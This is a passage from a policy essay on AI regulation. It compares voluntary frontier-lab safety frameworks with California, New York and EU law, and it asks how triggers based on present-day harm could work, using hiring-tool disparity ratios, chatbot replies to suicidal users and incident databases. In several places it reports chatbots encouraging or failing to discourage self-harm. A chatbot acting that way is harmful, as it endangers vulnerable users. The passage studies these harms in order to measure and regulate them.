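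A company that holds back without having promised to can also resume whenever it likes. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January. In both cases the company judges whether it has done enough. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. Without that explanation, the promise has no testable condition for stopping.

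Anthropic's new waiting period shows that a company acting alone may commit to less than it thinks is needed. For 14 days after a frontier model is ready, Anthropic will not use it to improve future models. Its chief executive, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The company may lengthen the period later. The voluntary period is probably so much shorter because a competitor that doesn't wait gains less from a 14-day gap than from a 90-day one.

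### What the law now enforces

Several laws now cover the same ground as the voluntary frameworks, but most of them leave the standard to the developer.

| Measure | Whose standard | What happens after a breach | Present-day harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The law's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, with thresholds set by the developer | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Partly, through risks to fundamental rights |
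| California, Senate Bill 53 | The developer's own framework | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Not in the required thresholds |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly the developer's own framework | Penalties of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations | Not in the required thresholds |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Nothing enforceable in court | No enforceable duty |

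California's law, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework or to mislead people about whether it is following it. That partly answers the critics, but a developer can still change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are small for these companies. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The fine alone might not deter a developer that expected to earn much more from an early release, though it could also lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken the law.

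The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. In the earlier flood example, thirty products together caused 6,000 additional deaths, but a regulator looking for one incident involving one model would have found nothing to act on.

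California may also be enforcing a different document from the one people have read. Anthropic addresses Senate Bill 53 through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the compliance document was weaker and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real".

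A company has an incentive to divide its promises this way. Once a law punishes breaches of a framework, each precise promise in it becomes a legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to make the framework vague and state its ambitions elsewhere. Enforcement could therefore make frameworks both more reliable and less demanding. Minimum standards in the law would limit this, because a company could not escape them by promising less.

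New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, in its final form, largely follows California's approach. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 introduces audits from 2028. Audits could show whether companies follow their written frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the documents. But an auditor who only checks a company against its own framework would have to pass one that kept a very weak promise.

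The EU has gone further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order its developer to reduce a serious risk. The developer still sets its own thresholds under the Code of Practice, but the Commission can decide that the developer's measures do not satisfy the Act, which gives an outside body the final say on some decisions that developers otherwise make alone.

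Its treatment of present-day harm is more mixed. The Act also covers hiring software, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of the duties for this software until December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendments banned, from December 2026, systems for making intimate images without consent. The EU acted quickly on this widely publicised harm, while job applicants have to wait over a year longer for protection than they would have under the original law.

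The White House accord is a voluntary commitment that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomes it as support for embedded evaluators, but nobody can take a signatory to court for ignoring it.

### Whether promises lead to law or replace it

Karnofsky conceded that voluntary commitments alone would not keep risks low and defended them partly as a prototype for regulation. In September 2024 he thought regulation might be possible in as little as two years. That prediction has been fairly accurate, since California's law was in force about sixteen months later. Anthropic and GovAI both credit the companies' frameworks with helping to shape the laws that followed. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because the laws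 rely on published frameworks.

The same resemblance supports the charge that companies shaped the law to suit themselves. California's earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual outside audits. After the governor vetoed it, legislators passed a bill that mainly requires developers to write a framework and follow it. Without voluntary frameworks to copy, legislators might have passed something stricter, or nothing. The governor's stated reasons for the veto do not settle this. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, an objection close to the one safety engineers make to capability thresholds.

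Companies have also tried to influence legislation. In 2026 Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. By the end of November Amodei was calling for a different kind of law. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" that leaves states free to go further. The change is welcome, but it also shows why legislators should not treat one company's current position as settled.

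Evidence that voluntary promises delay legislation is thinner. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and it can cite the accord when critics ask for a law. But it already opposed regulation and might have resisted a law just as firmly without the accord. Anthropic reported in February that safety had made little progress at the federal level because the government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Showing that the promises caused the delay would require evidence that officials or legislators dropped a specific measure because companies had promised to do the same thing voluntarily.

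The influence on scope is easier to see, since California's thresholds share the companies' focus on catastrophe. Attention has narrowed similarly elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They explain that the narrower scope complements other work, including a United Nations panel, so it doesn't mean they consider the omitted harms less important.

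Under Amodei's proposal, according to Mathur, regulators could block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model if they found its risks unacceptable. This would depart from the existing American approach, and a developer could not avoid the decision by rewriting its own framework. The proposal would do less for people harmed by ordinary products, such as the Raine family, for whom liability would matter more than any capability threshold. But Amodei also opposes any weakening of existing liability law. He writes that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

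## Whether a present-day harm trigger can work

A developer that promised only to act "if our product hurts people" could decide afterwards what counted as hurting them and what counted as acting. The Berkeley thresholds leave some of this open. A usable harm trigger has to settle five things in advance:

- a quantity that someone can observe, such as rejected applicants or dangerous replies
- a baseline, meaning the level to expect without the system
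- a causal link, or some reason to think the system produced the difference
- a party obliged to act, which must also be able to fix the problem
- a response, with a deadline

Several of these problems are easier to handle with capability thresholds, because a developer can test its own model and is clearly the one to hold it back. But harm happens to other people, often on the premises of a customer the developer knows little about.

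### A hiring tool with unequal results

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 200 applicants, and the tool shortlists 50 of the 100 from one group and 36 of the 100 from another. The second group's selection rate is 0.72 times the first's. Under the four-fifths rule, which American agencies have used since 1978, a selection rate below 0.8 times the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, according to the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). The employer must then show that its procedure is a valid way to choose people for the job. The rule therefore provides a quantity and a baseline, and a ratio below 0.8 starts an inquiry.

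With 100 people in each group, though, the ratio is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to just under 1, so the real disparity could be severe or close to zero. If the same rates held for 1,000 applicants in each group, the interval would run from about 0.65 to just under 0.8, and chance would be unlikely to explain the disparity. Small samples also produce frequent false alarms. With groups of 100, a tool with an underlying shortlisting rate of 50 per cent for both groups would still produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in ten. An employer that checked a new batch of that size every month would have a more than 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

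Under the EEOC guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, officials may look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

The problem is worse for intersecting groups because they are smaller. If the employer divides its 200 applicants by sex and five ethnic groups, it has ten groups averaging 20 people. If a tool shortlists half of all applicants and treats two groups of 20 identically, the ratio of their selection rates will still fall below four-fifths more than 40 per cent of the time. An employer that checks every combination will therefore find disparities that are due to chance, but if it ignores the combinations it may miss discrimination against Black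 women, for example. Reducing the chance disparities requires far more applicants, which usually means combining data from many employers. The guidelines require records by sex and by ethnic group, but not by the two together.

Even a reliable ratio of 0.72 is evidence about one employer's use of the tool, and not necessarily about the underlying model. The employer writes the job description, attracts the applicants and chooses how many to shortlist. The table shows how much the size of the shortlist matters. It assumes that the tool scores each applicant, that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the second group's average is slightly lower.

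| Share of first group shortlisted | Share of second group shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

The scores are the same in every row, but an employer that rejects only the weakest tenth of the first group passes easily, while one that accepts only the strongest tenth fails badly. Showing that the model is responsible would take more evidence, such as similar disparities at many employers with different applicants. A controlled test would be better, using pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of the applicant's group, so that there is no real difference in qualifications.

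A disparity in the tool's output can also disappear from the final hiring figures. If interviewers hire equal numbers from both groups, officials should usually leave the individual steps alone under the EEOC guidelines. That may be sensible for judging an employer, but a developer's trigger would have to be based on the tool's own output, since the next employer's interviewers may not correct the disparity.

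The guidelines put the duties on the "user" of a selection procedure, meaning the employer. The employer can stop using the tool but can't retrain the model. The developer can retrain the model but rarely sees who applied. The software vendor between them may be able to do some of what each can. According to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's suit against Workday and stressed that the vendor's own compliance matters if its tools make hiring decisions. A workable trigger could require the employer to share its figures with the vendor, and the vendor to withdraw the tool from that kind of job until it passed a paired test. The model's developer would have a duty only if the same fault appeared in several vendors' products.

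The American rules that would support such a trigger are weakening. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC took its guidance on AI hiring off its website in January 2025, though four states had passed laws on AI in employment by March 2026. In October 2026 the commission sent a rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines, probably including the advice on identifying adverse impact. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) notes that the underlying statute still allows claims over unequal results. A separate proposal to end the record-keeping rules may matter more here, because a company could keep 0.8 as its own floor, but nobody can calculate the ratio if employers stop recording who applied.

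### Chatbot users in distress

OpenAI has published a figure that looks like a ready-made harm trigger. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It doesn't give the number of users, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts it at roughly 800 million a week, which would mean about 1.2 million people have such conversations.

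OpenAI warns that this rough estimate may change materially and that finding most of these conversations means tolerating some false positives. At this scale, even a detection system that wrongly flagged only one in every 1,000 users who had shown no such signs would flag about 800,000 people each week.

Even if the figure is exactly right, it measures how many people bring their distress to ChatGPT, and many of them would have been in distress anyway. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* puts suicide deaths worldwide at more than 720,000 a year. At the world's average rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Users are not a random sample of humanity, so their baseline could be higher or lower. The 0.15 per cent would also rise if a chatbot saved lives by persuading more people to talk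 about suicidal thoughts and then seek help.

Comparing users with non-users would not solve this. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, so poor mental health may lead to heavy use rather than result from it. The same review cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 per cent of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is closer to a measure of harm than OpenAI's figure, but it depends on what respondents remembered and how they understood "encouraged". Researchers also know little about whom people would otherwise have turned to. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) called the rate at which people intend to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot unknown, and its study had 58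 participants.

OpenAI could make a better comparison by giving a randomly chosen group of users a new version of the chatbot slightly earlier than others and counting crises in both groups. Companies often release updates in stages, so this need not expose anyone to a version they would not have used anyway. Suppose each version went to 600,000 users who had shown signs of suicidal intent, and one in 1,000 of those with the old version, or about 600 people, needed emergency care within a month. If the new version were 20 per cent safer, that number would fall to about 480, and a difference that large would be hard to attribute to chance. But OpenAI doesn't know which users went to hospital, so someone would have to link its records to medical ones, with strong protection for very private information.

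A trigger could avoid much of this difficulty by counting dangerous replies, as the safety engineers' approach would suggest. Establishing that ChatGPT wrote a particular sentence doesn't require proving what caused a death. In the Raine case, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI has argued that any cause lay at least partly in Adam Raine's own "misuse" of the product. Reviewers could decide in an afternoon whether a reply encouraged suicide, without waiting for a court to settle that argument, which may take years.

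Clinicians would not always agree on which replies are dangerous. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in difficult conversations, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If a trigger took effect when 5 per cent of replies were rated dangerous, whether it was met could depend on which clinicians the company had hired. The definition of a dangerous reply would have to be narrow, for instance one that encourages suicide or helps someone plan it, and exclude replies that are merely clumsy.

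The rate also has to be measured in ordinary conversations. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult ones, OpenAI scored its updated model at 91 per cent compliant with its policies, up from 77 per cent for the previous version, but cautioned that such error rates don't represent normal use. For real traffic, it reported a 65 per cent fall in unsatisfactory replies about self-harm but didn't give the original rate. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people had originally received such a reply each week, 42,000 still would after the improvement, compared with 4,200 if the original rate was one in a hundred. A harm trigger requires that original rate, which OpenAI is in the best position to estimate.

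People outside the AI companies have only partial data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 69 messages in which participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In 56.4 per cent of those cases, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. Failures were therefore common in these logs, but the logs came from people caught in delusional spirals, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for all users.

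The chatbot case meets the last two requirements better than the hiring case does. OpenAI runs both the model and the product, so it is clearly the one that must act. It could also commit to a proportionate response, because it already re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models. For example, it might promise that if the rate of dangerous replies passed a set level in two consecutive weekly samples, it would send all sensitive conversations to the safest earlier version within 48 hours.

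### What incident records miss

For most harms, outsiders have no equivalent of OpenAI's conversation logs to study, so a trigger would often have to depend on reported incidents. The main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw count from any source depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. If use of the systems and the share of incidents reported both double, the count quadruples even if each use is no more likely to do harm.

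Their own case study shows how badly a count can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. For 2024 they found two matching entries, with one person in each. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them built on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the increase must have come from the composite accounts, so a trigger based on this count would have taken effect largely because someone published an estimate.

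Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and exposure separately and asking whether harm per use is rising. They call a trend "mitigating" if more people are exposed but each use does less harm. This is the right way to find out whether a product is becoming more dangerous, but total harm can still grow during a "mitigating" trend. If the number of users doubles and the rate of harm falls by 30 per cent, 40 per cent more people are hurt. A developer's trigger should probably use the rate, which the developer can most directly improve, while a government would also want to know the total.

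Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend when plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 and experts can't narrow them. This is honest research practice, but it would be a bad rule for a trigger because a developer could avoid acting by keeping poor records. The EEOC guidelines contain a useful alternative. If an employer has not kept the required data and employs fewer people from a group than expected from that group's share of the labour market, officials may infer that its hiring process has an adverse impact.

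News-based records also cover some companies and kinds of harm more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that these records overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI had the most incidents after Alphabet among the companies it counted, which may partly reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how many journalists write about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found no child's own account, because every report came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company. It adds that harms such as growing dependence are probably undercounted, because they rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

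The records are also weak evidence of causation. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* identified, in press coverage, at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. They may be right, but a belief reported in the press can justify an investigation more easily than a suspension.

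### Who must report, and who has a reason not to

Laws are beginning to require reports from the companies themselves. The table lists the main reporting duties as Mengesha and colleagues describe them, with a judgement on whether each would cover the two cases above.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Chatbot contributes to a suicide | Hiring tool discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model developer | Serious incidents | Yes, if someone establishes the link | Possibly |
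| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Serious incidents | Usually not, since most chatbots are outside this category | Yes, if it breaches equality law |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A few frontier developers | Much the same as in California | No | No |

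The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to health or a breach of rights. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. The EU therefore already has something close to the first part of a harm trigger, a defined set of harms that developers must report. A report may lead to an investigation, but no rule requires the developer to take a particular action after a given number of deaths or rejected applicants.

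A model developer can report only what it hears about. For general-purpose models, the EU reporting duty applies to the developer, not the businesses that use the model, so an employer could know about a discriminatory shortlist for months before the developer did. The reports also go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that when records stay inside companies, outsiders can't use them to find causes or hold anyone accountable.

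Companies could report fewer incidents if reports had consequences. A company that must suspend a product after 50 confirmed incidents has an incentive to confirm fewer than 50. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, already lists hesitant organisations and a lack of incentives among the existing barriers to reporting. Careful companies also look worse than careless ones, because the number of incidents a company finds depends partly on how much it spends on looking for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this bias in the counts of abuse and banned accounts that AI companies publish.

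This is the same incentive that discouraged Anthropic from declaring a higher capability threshold crossed, and there are ways to reduce it. An outside group could read a random sample of conversations, so that the count didn't depend on what the company chose to look for. Users, doctors and employers could report directly to a regulator. The law could also punish concealment much more heavily than the fault. American aviation goes further and generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. That works for learning about mistakes, but a report that sets off a trigger has to have consequences. The rules could require the developer to fix the product without fining it for reporting honestly.

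### Acting before the proof is complete

The most obvious objection to a harm trigger is that it takes effect only after someone has been hurt. This objection is decisive for an engineered pandemic, as Karnofsky's argument from prevention shows. But a hiring tool that has treated 1,000 people unfairly will probably do the same to the next 1,000, and a trigger can still protect them. The pauses prompted by incidents in 2026 suggest that developers can stop work quickly once something has gone wrong.

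Product safety law uses triggers of this kind, and some apply before anyone is hurt. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must notify the regulator within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company that isn't sure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. If the law covered chatbots, a test in which a chatbot encouraged suicide would be relevant even if no user had been hurt.

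Another American rule requires a manufacturer to report a particular model of product if at least three suits over deaths or grievous injuries end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The threshold is clear and hard to dispute, but the rule would have been slow to catch a problem with ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times, the *New York Times* reported four wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in November 2025, but a suit counts under this rule only when it has ended.

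A recall also doesn't have to take a product off the market permanently. American carmakers must notify the road safety regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and then normally fix it free of charge. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over safeguards in Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, the remedy was a software update. AI developers can change a hosted chatbot at least as easily, but they can't change copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

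Drug safety rules deal better with the problem of causation. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 calendar days of learning about it, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was responsible, and the report isn't an admission that it was. Analysts then look for events that are reported disproportionately often for one drug. If 3 per cent of all reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 per cent for other drugs, the ratio is 3. Under a common rule of thumb, a signal is worth investigating if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the result passes a statistical test to screen out chance.

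The method doesn't require anyone to know how many people took the drug, which would make it useful for AI. A regulator could check whether self-harm accounts for a larger share of complaints about one chatbot than of complaints about its competitors. Publicity could distort this comparison, because a famous lawsuit may prompt similar complaints about the same company. A larger share should therefore lead to closer study before any lasting restriction.

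A trigger based on present-day harm can work quickly. In July 1999, American health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine for infants after 15 reports of a type of bowel obstruction, before they knew how great the risk was. Further studies found a link, the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, and later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. Officials could act on so few reports partly because doctors had a rough idea of how often the condition occurred without the vaccine, and because a temporary suspension was easier to justify than a permanent ban.

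Chatbots have no such baseline. Drugs also differ in that a regulator has usually examined them before they go on sale, and their chemistry stays the same. A developer may change its model every few weeks, so last month's reports may describe a product that no longer exists. But an AI company can keep an exact record of which version each user talked to and what it wrote, which is much better evidence than most doctors have about a patient's medicines.

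### Whether a right can have a permitted quantity

Some people would object to any numerical threshold. A floor of 0.8 seems to allow an employer to shortlist women at four-fifths the rate of men, and a limit of 100 dangerous replies a week seems to make the first 99 acceptable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds of this general kind draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which concerns overall welfare, and less on individual liberties, but they add that the design can take other principles into account. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

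The objection is right that staying below the threshold must not protect a company from lawsuits, because the threshold would then be a licence to discriminate. But a trigger can leave individuals' legal claims unchanged and still determine when a developer has to act on its own initiative. The EEOC guidelines work this way, since a ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact.

For some harms, such as sexual images of children, one confirmed case should oblige the developer to act. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will probably fail somewhere every week, so a rule that shut it down after a single failure would amount to a ban. It makes more sense to require the developer to report and repair every case, and to suspend the product only if the failure rate shows that the repairs aren't working.

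The US government has criticized numerical floors for the opposite reason. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the EEOC's guidelines adopted an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. In its announcement, the Justice Department wrote that the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. It is concerned that an employer who fears a ratio of 0.72 can raise it by choosing applicants by race. The opinion states the executive branch's position, not a court's ruling, but the incentive it describes is real. A developer could likewise adjust a tool's scores for one group until the ratio reached 0.8, without fixing the original fault. The developer has less reason to do that if the trigger requires an investigation and a paired test than if it only requires a better ratio.

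### Harms with no clear moment of crossing

Slow harms are the hardest to fit into an if-then commitment, and counting dangerous replies would miss them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes users who drift into delusions or crisis over days or weeks, and observes that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. It also mentions disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, which can develop without any reply that a reviewer would call unsafe.

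A developer can respond by checking on fixed dates instead of waiting for an event. It could promise to measure emotional dependence every three months and to act if the share of affected users exceeded a set level, whenever in the quarter the increase occurred. The level would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are the 0.8 floor and most capability thresholds.

The baseline must then stay fixed. Mengesha and colleagues treat a trend as flat if it changes by less than about 5 per cent between two periods, which is reasonable when estimates are noisy. But if a company compared each year only with the previous one, harm could grow by 4 per cent a year and be 48 per cent higher after ten years without ever counting as an increase. OpenAI avoided a similar problem in its biological weapons threshold by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021.

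A trigger's definitions also have to stay fixed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable. Improving a measure is good practice, but it could also let a company avoid a trigger it would have met under the old measure. The company could prevent this by running both measures for a year or two, as statistical agencies sometimes do when they revise an index.

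None of this helps when the damage comes from many companies. In the flood example, none of the thirty companies could have seen the combined effect of their products. A public body would have to measure public trust in the authorities and decide how much of any decline to attribute to AI. It would then have to tell thirty companies what to do, even though each could reasonably reply that its own product had changed almost nothing.
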